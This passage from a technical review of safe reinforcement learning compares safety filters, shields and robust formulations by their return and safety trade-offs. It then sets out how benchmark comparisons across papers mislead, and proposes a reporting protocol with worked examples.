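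Zhang and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep out of an area where a person might stand. When it only had to walk, FAITH kept 97 percent of the unfiltered agent's return and raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4 to 99.95 percent. A simplified barrier added to the unfiltered agent after training did nearly as well at its best setting, with practically the same return and 99.71 percent of episodes safe. This barrier has no certificate for the whole body because it treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly.

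The loss of return was much larger when someone pushed the simulated humanoid. FAITH lost 35 percent of the unfiltered return because the robot learned to fall away from the person and give up its balance. The simplified barrier lost 6 percent at its most cautious setting. FAITH was safe in 85.5 percent of episodes and the barrier in 84.5 percent, a difference small enough to be chance in 4,096 episodes. In the episodes that every method failed, the robot went less far into the protected area with FAITH, by an average of 15 centimetres compared with 17.

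### Removing the shield from training and testing

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning When to Act* that agents controlled their systems worse without a safety layer. Their agents choose both an action and how long to wait before the next update. Longer waits reduce sensing and communication, but a pendulum can fall during the wait. The layer predicts the pendulum's tilt at the next update. If the tilt would be too large, a backup controller takes over and updates as often as possible.

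The table gives the average wait in seconds, where longer is better. The agents learned with DQN, using three seeds.

| System | With the layer | Without it | Soft penalty only | Steps on which the layer acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.37% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.04% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 1.96% |

The agents without the layer also let the cart and the quadrotor drift two to three times as far from their targets. The layer rarely acted in the tests, so much of its benefit probably came from its use in training, although a single intervention can keep an episode from failing.

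Haroon and colleagues compared agents trained and tested with the layer to agents trained and tested without its overrides or its penalty. They did not train agents with the layer and then test them without it, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents depended on it. On all three systems, agents with a soft penalty for unsafe predictions but no overrides did worse than agents with the layer. This suggests that the overrides themselves helped, though the size of the soft penalty also changed during training.

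The results conflict with Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion about on-policy learning. On the pendulum, with the layer in place, PPO reached an average wait of only about 0.09 seconds, while DQN's best setting reached 0.397 seconds. Haroon and colleagues think algorithms that store and reuse old experience learn more easily from rare, large penalties. Which kind of algorithm benefits more from a filter may therefore depend on the reward.

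The certificate in this study is narrow. For the three systems in the table, the researchers prove that no backup action moves a linearised model further from equilibrium, by a measure that combines all its state variables. This does not guarantee that the tilt stays within its limit, and the real equations are not linear. For a larger, three-dimensional quadrotor, even this proof fails at the shortest update interval they chose. They still tested the layer at that interval, with a single seed. The average wait was about the same with the layer (0.302 seconds) as without it (0.310 seconds), but the quadrotor rolled about twice as much without it. The layer never acted in the tests, so any benefit must have come from training.

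## How much return do robust formulations give up?

A policy that suits the expected model may do badly when the real system differs from it, for example because the brakes have worn down. A robust formulation starts from a set U of possible models and looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them:

maximise over π: the minimum over M in U of J(π, M)

Here J(π, M) is the expected return of policy π when the system follows model M. One member of the set, M₀, is the expected or nominal model.

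Training on this objective gives an agent no certificate, because even the policy with the best worst-case return may crash. A certified layer built for bounded disturbances solves a different problem:

maximise over π: J(π, M₀), subject to no violation under any M in U

The predictive filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues follows this pattern. Any return that such a layer gives up under M₀ is lost to caution. That caution reduces violations but does not necessarily raise the worst-case return.

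### Nominal loss and worst-case gain

Suppose one policy is the best under the expected model and another is the best in the worst case:

| | Return under the expected model | Return under the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy | 100 | 20 |
| Robust policy | 85 | 70 |

There are two ways to compare them:

nominal loss = J(nominal policy, M₀) − J(robust policy, M₀) = 100 − 85 = 15

worst-case gain = min J(robust policy, M) − min J(nominal policy, M) = 70 − 20 = 50

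A researcher can therefore report that robustness loses 15 or gains 50, and both figures are correct. Which policy is better on average depends on the probability p of the bad model. They break even when:

100(1 − p) + 20p = 85(1 − p) + 70p, so p = 15/65 ≈ 0.23

In general, p is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. This assumes that the same model is worst for both policies, which isn't always true.

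If the nominal and robust policies are both exactly optimal, the choice of test determines the result, because no policy can beat the nominal one under the expected model or the robust one in the worst case. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) gives a theorem showing that, for certain sets of models, both statements hold from every starting state. Trained agents fall short of the optimum, so a robust agent sometimes gets a higher return than the nominal agent under the expected model too. When it does, the nominal agent must have failed to learn the optimal policy for that model.

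The nominal loss can also be larger than robustness requires. A third policy might earn 70 under the bad model, like the robust policy, but 95 under the expected one. Both policies solve the robust problem, but under the expected model the robust policy loses 15 and the third policy only 5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, proves that at least one solution of the worst-case problem is on the Pareto front across the models, but other solutions need not be. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, therefore look among the policies with the best worst case for one that also does as well as possible when conditions are less adverse.

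Robust training can improve worst-case return by a large amount or not at all. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that, even with only two models in the uncertainty set, a non-robust policy's worst-case return can be lower than the robust policy's by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). The largest possible return grows at the same rate, so the non-robust policy can be about as bad as an arbitrary one. The theorem only shows that such problems exist.

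### What happens as the assumed disturbance grows

In *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), Goyal and Grand-Clement measured both sides of the trade-off between return and robustness at three disturbance sizes. In their healthcare example, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five health states. Lower doses earn more reward while the patient lives, and death earns nothing. The doctor has estimated probabilities for how each dose changes the patient's health, and the disturbance size τ is the largest error allowed in any of them.

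No agent learns anything here. Goyal and Grand-Clement computed the policies from known models, so the results contain no learning loss. There is no separate safety constraint either, and so no count of violations. They scaled the returns so that the nominal policy earns 100 under the expected model. In the first version, the errors in each health state are independent of those in the others:

| Assumed error τ | Nominal policy, worst case | Robust policy, expected model | Robust policy, worst case | Nominal loss | Worst-case gain |
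|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45.75 | 91.48 | 52.09 | 8.52 | 6.34 |
| 0.07 | 37.37 | 91.35 | 44.39 | 8.65 | 7.02 |
| 0.09 | 31.51 | 89.56 | 38.69 | 10.44 | 7.18 |

Most of the loss occurs at the smallest disturbance, and raising τ from 0.05 to 0.09 adds less than 2 points. At τ = 0.09, the nominal policy loses 68 points in its worst case, and the robust policy recovers only about 7 of them. If each policy faced its own worst model with probability p and the expected model otherwise, the robust policy would do better on average only for p above about 0.55 to 0.59.

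In the second version, a few shared factors, such as genetics, drive the errors in all the health states together. At τ = 0.05, the robust policy has the same expected and worst-case returns as the nominal one. At 0.07, its return under the expected model drops to 92.92, for a worst-case gain of only 0.55. At 0.09, the return is still 92.92, and the worst-case gain is 0.93. The return drops in a jump because the robust policy here is one of a finite number of dosing rules and changes only when another rule does better in the worst case.

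Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the policies on 10,000 random models in which every probability could be wrong by up to τ. At τ = 0.05, the policy with the same returns as the nominal one averaged 82.1, and the policy built for independent errors averaged 74.5. The second policy's return is 8.5 points lower under the expected model and 7.6 points lower on random models, but 6.3 points higher in the worst case.

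In a second example, about when to repair a machine, robustness mattered much less. With independent errors and τ = 0.09, the robust policy lost 2.19 points under the expected model and gained 1.16 in the worst case. With shared factors, it was identical to the nominal policy at all three disturbance sizes.

### Robust agents with a cost limit

In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained agents to keep their average cost below a limit even when the robot's body changed. An earlier study, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019), found that robust agents earned more return than ordinary ones in nine perturbed tasks, but it examined only return.

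The 2020 agents act only in the expected environment. At each step, the simulator also computes where the same action would have led in two altered environments, such as one with a heavier pole. A fully robust agent updates its estimates using the lowest future return and the highest future cost across the three environments. These two values may come from different environments, so the agent can prepare for a combination that no single environment produces.

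Mankowitz and colleagues used six tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, and two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, with five seeds each. They then tested the agents on nine or ten new versions of each task. The maximum return is 1,000, and the overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit:

| The agent is robust in | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
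|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making the agents robust in cost cut the overshoot by more than a third, but making them robust only in return hardly reduced it. Agents robust in both also earned the most return, by 61 points with D4PG and 154 with DMPO, though the D4PG gain is smaller than the reported spread of the results. None of the agents was safe, since an overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit on five of the six tasks.

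These figures are averages over altered environments, so they don't measure the nominal loss or the worst-case gain. Many of the test environments were also outside the agents' training range. The four-legged robot trained with shin lengths from 0.25 to 0.70, but its tests started at 0.85. Even a perfect solution to the worst-case objective has no guarantee outside the training range.

On the walker task with altered thigh lengths, agents that were robust in cost stayed well below the limit in both the expected environment and a new one. Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledge that such agents may be too conservative. With D4PG, they also tried averaging the return over the training environments instead of taking the lowest. This softer version scored 723 with an overshoot of 0.12, close to the fully robust agent, but it tended to do worse when the changes were large.

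### What the robustness suites test

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark suite for worst-case return, with six simulated control tasks and two types of uncertainty set. Researchers often estimate the worst case by testing an agent on a grid of environments and taking the lowest return. The true minimum may lie between grid points, so apart from random variation between episodes, this estimate can be too high but not too low.

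*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) reports the worst and the average return over such a grid in separate tables, so readers can see when the two rankings disagree, which they can do sharply. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, a non-robust agent had a good average return on simulated robots with disturbed actions, but its return fell drastically in the worst case. By contrast, *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) ranks methods by normalised worst-case scores, and one version of its method scored, on average, about twice as high as the previous best. That is good evidence of a worst-case gain, but these scores don't measure how much nominal return the method gave up.

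*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a much broader suite of more than 60 tasks. Users can disturb what the agent observes, what it does or how the environment behaves. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and can act during both training and testing or only during testing. On a running robot, Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. The return of standard agents fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when they had trained without noise.

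Two constrained algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, were also tested on a walking robot, with noise of 0.15 or 0.3 in either the actions or the cost signal. CRPO soon got worse. PCRPO held up better and even performed better with noise than without it, so its nominal loss on this task appears to be negative. The noise probably helped PCRPO learn, because an agent can't gain from a disturbance it could have ignored.

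Random noise is a poor test of worst-case performance. When Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose the disturbances to a four-legged robot's observations, the return fell further than it did with uniform noise from the same range of 0.2 to 0.8. Even this lower return is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, since a stronger adversary might reduce it further.

### Filters that allow for a disturbance

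A robust barrier filter checks its condition against every disturbance in a set, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes. The car from the earlier examples shows what this costs. At 45 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, with brakes of 8 metres per second squared and a gain of 0.5, the ordinary filter demanded braking of at least 4. Now suppose that wind or a slope can change the acceleration by up to 1 in either direction. The car can count on only 7 of its 8 units of braking, so its stopping distance grows from 25 to 28.6 metres and h falls from 20 to 16.4. The filter must also allow for the worst push at this moment:

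u ≤ 7 × (0.5 × 16.4 / 20 − 1) − 1 ≈ −5.1

The car has to brake at 5.1 instead of 4. On a level road in still air, this extra braking is nominal loss.

A disturbance observer can recover some of this loss by estimating the disturbance as the car drives. If it estimates zero disturbance with an error of at most 0.2, the filter can replace the final 1 in the formula with 0.2 and require braking of only 4.3. The stopping distance must still allow for a later disturbance.

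Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, combined a disturbance observer with a learning agent. They report fewer violations and faster learning than with a barrier filter that learns its model from data, in simulations of a wheeled robot and a planar quadrotor. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, combined an observer with a learned correction to the model. On Safety Gym tasks with the Point and Car robots, they report better results than with either part alone. Both studies compare ways of handling a disturbance, so neither measures the nominal loss. Measuring it would require comparing the robust filter with one that assumes no disturbance, on a system that has none.

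The size of the disturbance set matters just as much when the model is a neural network. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give the example of a car whose steering command sometimes flips from left to right. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because flipping a steering command of zero changes nothing. But if the set includes motions the real car could never make, the filter may predict that the car will swerve into the obstacle and reject the safe action. Seo and Bajcsy therefore use recorded data to limit the set to plausible outcomes.

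On a real robot arm, one filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent. A related method, which picks the action whose worst plausible outcome is best, raised the success rate from 35 to 70 percent. Robustness and task performance improved together, which makes sense if the learned model was often too optimistic. The filter has no hard certificate, and the tests did not isolate the expected or the worst conditions, so they do not measure the return lost under the former or gained under the latter.

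### A shield that learns its safe set from data

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, build a shield without knowing the system's dynamics. They look for a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The uncertainty comes from limited data, so the shield estimates the probability of staying inside after each action and subtracts a margin for error. It certifies the action only if:

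estimated probability − margin ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose ε is 0.05, so the shield allows an action only if its estimated probability of being safe, minus a margin for error, is at least 0.95. If the estimate is 0.97 and the margin is 0.04, the result is 0.93 and the shield blocks the action. If more data reduces the margin to 0.01, the result is 0.96 and the shield allows it. The return lost to caution can therefore shrink as the agent gathers experience, whereas it stays constant under a fixed disturbance bound.

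The algorithm finds the set by starting with the whole region the designer calls safe, removing the states that fail the test, and repeating until no more states fail. The set must then pass a check on a second, independent batch of data before the agent may use it. The method needs a small safe set to start from, and it assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action.

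Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They used 30 seeds and two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA:

| | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without the shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with the shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA without the shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
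| SARSA with the shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The improvement in safety is far too large to be due to chance, but both changes in reaching the goal could be. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield held SARSA back because the car needs speed to escape the valley, and the shield blocks some fast movements near the edge of the safe set. Average returns were broadly similar with and without the shield, but runs ended at different times, so the later averages cover fewer seeds.

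The experiment did not vary the size of the disturbance. Its guarantee is also weaker than the clean runs might suggest, because the proof covers one set checked once against fresh data. Hashimoto and colleagues say that, without a further proof, a procedure that keeps updating the shield during training is a practical template motivated by the theory.

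## Why do comparisons across papers mislead, and what would make them fair?

Hamilton and colleagues trained their 880 agents after trying to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original source code. They found that in the published comparisons, the safe methods were given an easier problem than the ordinary methods. When they accounted for this, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared.

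They list three unfair advantages that researchers gave the safe agents. Researchers started the safe agents from a narrower range of states, made the ordinary agents learn to recover from failures that no real system could recover from, and tuned only the safe method's settings. Many papers also reported results from a single random seed, which let researchers choose a flattering run.

Hamilton and colleagues don't name the studies they reran or give any figures from the reruns, so readers can't check their "almost all" claim. The nearest evidence in their own results comes from Cheng and colleagues' pendulum task, where unfiltered agents already scored so close to the maximum that a filter could barely improve the score. The mechanisms behind the claim are easier to check, and other studies provide figures for several of them.

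### Starting states and failures that nobody can undo

The pendulum must stay within 1 radian of upright. Hamilton and colleagues started every agent, with or without a filter, within 0.8 radians of upright and at no more than 1 radian per second, which gives a filter enough time to act. Suppose another study used these starting states for its filtered agent but let the unfiltered one start at any angle. The unfiltered agent would begin outside the limit in 68 percent of its episodes and have to learn to swing the pendulum up as well as balance it.

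The same problem arises if an episode continues after the pendulum falls, so Hamilton and colleagues end the episode when the pendulum passes the limit. They let an episode continue after a violation that a real system could survive, such as exceeding a speed limit.

Ending episodes early can reward failure, as it did in Sauer's MidObstacle task. The pendulum's original reward was never above zero, so an agent that wobbled through all 200 steps at −0.5 per step would earn −100, while one that fell after 10 steps at −1 per step would earn −10. Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the reward at every step, which would change these totals to 900 and 40.

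### One algorithm, three scores

CRAX and two other studies report results for PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained algorithm, with the Point robot on the Push task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, used it as a baseline for an agent that picks subgoals while a planner finds a collision-free path to each. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, used it as a reference for agents that learn the constraint from human preferences.

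| Study | Suite | Budget per episode | Steps per episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Safety Gym | 0 | 1,000 | −5.61 | 6.61 |
| Li and colleagues | Safety-Gymnasium | 35 | 1,000 | 4.77 | 36.17 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX | 25 | 2,000 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

The rising scores are not evidence of progress, because the papers used different budgets and tasks. Yang and colleagues say their budget of 0, where earlier work used 25, made the Lagrangian methods unstable and their rewards much worse. Tomilin and colleagues changed the task, adding more goals and denser hazards, and doubled the episode length.

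Even an identical budget can mean different things. CRAX allows a cost of 25 per episode on every task, but its episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps, so the budget per step is ten times larger on Reach (0.125) than on Push (0.0125). A budget stated as 0.025 per step is equivalent to the familiar 25 per episode when episodes last 1,000 steps, and a reader who mistakes it for a per-episode limit will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

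Li and colleagues defend using different budgets for different tasks because, in their view, a loose uniform budget puts no pressure on agents in easy tasks and a tight one makes hard tasks infeasible. They chose 5 for three running robots, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. This is sensible for comparing algorithms within a task, but it prevents comparisons with papers that chose other budgets. It also doesn't help with certified layers, which require a budget of zero, so a task that is infeasible at zero needs a different layout.

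Papers also differ in how strictly they apply the budget. Yang and colleagues set a budget of 0 but label a result unsafe only if its cost is above 10. Li and colleagues treat PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs as an upper bound on performance, although its average cost exceeded the budget on three of their six robot tasks. On Goal, its average cost was 20.70 against a budget of 20, which would be a failure under Safety Gym's strict rule.

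Small differences in software matter too. In Tomilin and colleagues' comparison on the ant task, PPO-Lagrangian reached about the same final reward in CRAX as in Safety-Gymnasium. But it started near −10 in CRAX and near −175 in Safety-Gymnasium, because the two programs limit the size of actions differently and the reward penalises large ones. The two versions also had different network sizes and optimiser settings, which Tomilin and colleagues did not try to match. The CRAX agent reached its plateau after about 1 million steps, and the Safety-Gymnasium agent after about 1.9 million. A comparison at 1 million steps would have shown the CRAX agent clearly ahead, even though both used the same algorithm on nearly the same task.

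### Tuning can reverse a ranking

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much the learning settings matter. They varied one setting at a time on level 1 of Point Push, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run. The entropy coefficient rewards the agent for varying its actions, and the clip limits how far one update can change the policy. FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, doesn't use a clip.

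| Setting | Value | PPO-Lagrangian reward | FOCOPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | | 25.3 | 50.3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 10.1 | 49.8 |
| | 0.001 | 51.4 | 47.7 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 4.7 | 53.5 |
| | 0.02 | 70.1 | 29.3 |
| Clip | 0.2 | 74.7 | |
| | 0.1 | 81.2 | |

Changing only the learning rate raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 10.1 to 51.4. Its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1 throughout, so none of the gain came from taking more risks.

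The entropy results show why giving both methods the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. With an entropy coefficient of 0, FOCOPS earned 11 times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but with a coefficient of 0.02, PPO-Lagrangian earned more than twice as much as FOCOPS. The choice of coefficient therefore determined which method did better. Default settings aren't neutral either. The defaults in CRAX come from Brax, an earlier simulator, whose developers tuned them for robots that walk without constraints. A fair study tunes each method separately, with the same number of attempts for each.

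The estimated loss of return depends just as much on tuning. In the main CRAX results, PPO-Lagrangian scored 26.6 on this task and unconstrained PPO scored 64.5, a loss of 59 percent. Tuning raised PPO-Lagrangian's score to 81.2, which is 26 percent above the same baseline, as if the constraint had increased reward. But the sweep left out unconstrained PPO, which would probably also have improved with a smaller clip. Hamilton and colleagues criticize this kind of gain.

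Their own study may have a milder form of the problem. They say they used established settings to limit the effect of tuning. For spacecraft docking, however, PPO's learning rate of 0.001344 and discount factor of 0.988633 look like the result of an automatic search, while SAC's settings are all round numbers. This is another reason to doubt their conclusion that PPO benefits more from a filter than SAC does.

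### When does the episode end?

Yang and colleagues scored their finished agents under two rules. In one test, an episode ended as soon as the robot pushed the box to its goal. In the other, a new goal appeared after each success until step 1,000. The table gives the average cost of CPO, one of their baselines:

| Robot | Episode ends at the first success | New goals until step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
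| Point | 5.04 | 16.45 |
| Car | 14.44 | 30.35 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 0.01 |

With a cost limit of 10, CPO on the Point robot is safe if episodes end when the robot succeeds, but unsafe if they continue. It succeeded in 77 percent of the episodes that could end early, so it usually had less time to touch anything. Its cost more than tripled when episodes could not end early, although Yang and colleagues describe the costs under the two rules as slightly different.

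The ant's cost changed in the opposite direction. CPO almost never succeeded with the ant, so the rule can't have shortened many episodes. A few bad episodes in the first test are a more likely explanation. Readers can't convert a cost measured under one rule into a cost under the other. A study could avoid the problem by dividing total cost by total steps, but papers often omit the average episode length this requires.

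A finished policy's score also depends on how it picks actions. During training, an agent usually draws each action at random from a distribution. Yang and colleagues tested with the average action instead. Without the randomness, an agent that drives close to obstacles may touch them less often. Their own planner also gave collisions a fixed weight during training to save time, but in testing it adjusted the weight until the path was safe. This is a reasonable design, but the test results don't measure how safe the agent was during training.

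### What only the filter knows

A filter needs information about the system that an ordinary agent may have to learn. Yang and colleagues' planner uses estimates of where the obstacles are and information about which objects are harmful to touch. To measure how much errors in the position estimates mattered, they gave the planner the true positions. The reward of their simplest robot, which can move directly to any nearby point, rose from 4.31 to 10.00, and its cost stayed at zero. The Car robot's reward rose from 4.57 to 5.33, and the Point robot's hardly changed.

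The simplest robot's reward more than doubled with the same planner and learning algorithm. A study that gives the filter true positions but the baseline only lidar readings may attribute a gain of this size to filtering.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether their agent benefited from using a controller that had already learned to drive to a nearby point. They gave the same kind of controller to PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 0.16 with the Point robot, compared with 5.69 for their own agent. The controller alone evidently doesn't explain the difference. However, they report no baseline that received the planner's obstacle positions, so the value of the planning remains uncertain.

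Their planner also needs far more computing at run time, averaging 0.083 seconds per step against 0.00017 for the baselines, a nearly 500-fold difference. The simulated return doesn't reflect this delay, because the simulation pauses while the planner computes. A real robot would keep moving. If it had to act 50 times a second, the planner would have only 0.02 seconds per step and would be too slow at its measured speed, so its simulated return would be a poor guide to how the robot would perform.

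### Training length and success thresholds

Which of two methods ranks higher can change during training. Besides final reward, Tomilin and colleagues report the area under each method's reward curve, divided by the length of training and the best final reward on that task. A method that improves early scores high on this measure. Across the eight level 1 tasks, P3O averaged 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and a variant called PPOPID 0.48. This ranking differed from the ranking by final reward. P3O also had the largest cumulative violation during training on every task but one.

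A fair comparison should also count the training of any part of a method that was trained in advance. Yang and colleagues started their agent's learning curve at 1 million steps to include the training of its driving controller. Oh and colleagues did not count the 2 million steps that trained their filter's fallback policy in the comparison.

The choice of success threshold can also change which method looks better. In Daneshmand and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, PPO-Lagrangian beat SafeExplorer on both reliability and falls at a low reward threshold, but not at higher ones.

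### How many runs are enough?

Training involves chance, so the same program can produce a good agent with one random seed and a useless one with another. If the returns from n runs have a standard deviation s, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the average return extends this far on each side:

half-width = t · s / √n

The factor t accounts for the uncertainty in s when n is small. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. The half-width is therefore about 9.0s with two runs, 2.5s with three, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten.

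Tomilin and colleagues measured the same pattern by training every method 20 times on each level 1 task. The half-width was about 90 percent of the average score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. Additional seeds reduced it much less. With ten seeds, it was about 5 percent on the easiest tasks and still about 30 percent on the hardest, where agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

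A narrow interval can be misleading. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The researchers could not have detected this from those three runs alone.

Even within the CRAX paper, some differences are unexplained. On level 1 of Reacher Reach, PPOSauté has a reward of 176.6 in the main results (ten seeds) but 24.8 in the settings sweep (three seeds), although the listed settings and training length are the same. If those three runs were among the ten, the other seven would need to average about 242, well above the 205.9 of unconstrained PPO. The gap between the two experiments therefore probably isn't due to chance alone. If results can vary this much within one paper, similar differences between papers are hard to interpret.

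Choosing the best run creates a predictable bias. If returns follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who compares the best run of a new method with the average run of an old one will therefore usually find an improvement, even if the two methods are identical. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends using at least five seeds and reporting the spread of the results.

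Some researchers use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs return 0, 0, 58, 60, 61, 61, 62 and 66. The interquartile mean is 60, which is typical of the six successful runs, whereas the two failures pull the ordinary mean down to 46. The interquartile mean is useful for summarizing return, as long as the paper also reports that two of the eight runs failed.

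The interquartile mean can be dangerously misleading for safety cost because it discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. If six runs have a cost of 0 and the other two have costs of 90 and 110, the mean is 25 but the interquartile mean is 0, which hides the two runs a safety engineer needs to know about. A paper should report the mean cost, the cost of the worst run and the number of runs with any violation.

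### A reporting protocol

Each of these problems has a remedy that researchers can apply before publication:

| Source of error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Starting states | Use the same distribution for all methods, in training and in tests. If the filter needs safe starting states, give them to the baseline too. |
| Unrecoverable failures | End the episode for every method, and check that failing early can't raise the return. |
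| Budget | State it per episode and per step, and fix the pass mark in advance. Include a budget of zero when one method has a certificate. |
| Tuning | Allow every method, including the unconstrained baseline, the same number of trials. Use new seeds for the final runs. |
| Episode length | Publish return and cost for every step of full-length test episodes. |
| Information | List what each method observes and knows. Test the baseline with the filter's information, or the filter with the baseline's. |
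| Computing | Count the steps used to train the filter, and report the time per action. |
| Training length | Show the whole learning curve and compare the methods at more than one point. |
| Success threshold | Report several thresholds, with the share of runs that reach each one. |
| Chance | Report every run, with a confidence interval for the difference between the methods. |

For a certified layer, the paper should also state the model and the disturbance bound used in the proof, since an agent usually earns less reward when its layer allows for larger disturbances. It should also report each agent's results with the layer on and off, so that readers can distinguish the reward lost by adding the layer from the effect of training with it.

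### Two invented agents under three protocols

Suppose two robots deliver parcels in a warehouse and earn a reward of 1 for each delivery. One has a safety filter, delivers a parcel every 50 steps and never collides. The other has no filter and learned from penalties. It delivers a parcel every 40 steps, but each trip has a 10 percent chance of a collision, which lasts 8 steps and doesn't slow the robot down. In 1,000 steps it makes 25 deliveries and has 2.5 collisions on average, for a cost of 20 if each step in collision counts as 1.

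| Protocol | Filtered robot | Penalty-trained robot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 | 20 | 25 | Penalty-trained |
| Deliveries before the first collision, up to 1,000 steps | 20 | 8.4 | Filtered |
| Share of first parcels delivered within 45 steps, with an average cost below 10 | 0% | 100% | Penalty-trained |

The robots behave identically in all three rows. The 8.4 is the sum of 0.9ᵏ for k from 1 to 25, because the robot completes its kth delivery only if its first k trips are free of collisions. In the last row, a limit of 60 steps instead of 45 would give both robots 100 percent.

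Under the reporting protocol, the researchers would publish full-length episodes, and readers could use them to calculate every figure in the table. The researchers would report 20 deliveries and no collisions per 1,000 steps for one robot, and 25 deliveries and 2.5 collisions per 1,000 steps for the other.

They would also have to check that both robots had equal tuning and the same information. Suppose they had tried 20 settings for the filtered robot and only the defaults for its rival. With equal tuning, the rival delivers 28 parcels and collides on the same share of its trips. Suppose also that the filter knew the exact position of every shelf, while the rival had only estimates from its sensors. With the same kind of estimates, the filtered robot needs wider margins and delivers 17 parcels. The difference has grown from 5 parcels to 11, or 39 percent of the rival's deliveries.

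If the number of deliveries has a standard deviation of 3 between training runs, the original difference would have been 5 ± 6.8 with three runs of each method, too uncertain to show which robot is faster. With ten runs of each, the new difference is 11 ± 2.8.

The loss of 11 parcels still combines the effects of the constraint, the filter's caution and imperfect learning. And if the warehouse can't accept any collisions, it can't use the penalty-trained robot, so the relevant comparison is with that same robot with the filter added after training. If that robot delivers 15 parcels, training with the filter adds 2 more.

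### Is the protocol worth the expense?

Much of the protocol requires almost no extra computation. Researchers can apply different budgets, thresholds and stopping rules to the same recorded test episodes, and they can switch a filter on and off without training a new agent. Tuning and repeated runs require most of the computation. If researchers test 20 settings with three seeds per setting for each of two methods, then do ten final runs per method, the study needs 140 training runs.

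On CRAX, a PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, so 140 such runs would take about 30 hours. The fastest rate Tomilin and colleagues measured on Safety-Gymnasium was about 20,000 steps per second. At that rate, simulation alone would take 40 days for the same number of runs and steps. They estimate that their full evaluation took two weeks on CRAX and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

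Certified layers make this worse because they add computation to every step. At the test speed of Yang and colleagues' planner, one run of 10 million steps would take nearly ten days without parallel computing, and few research groups could complete 140 such runs.

A smaller tuning study would keep most of the benefit. In the CRAX sweeps, safety-specific settings changed the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O by a factor of about 2.5 at most, while the entropy coefficient changed PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push by a factor of 15. Researchers with little computing time should therefore tune the ordinary learning settings first. Trying two alternatives each for the learning rate, entropy coefficient and clip, one at a time, takes seven configurations including the defaults. With three seeds per configuration and five final runs per method, comparing two methods takes 52 runs instead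 of 140. This could miss good combinations of settings, but it would catch errors like the ones in the Point Push table.

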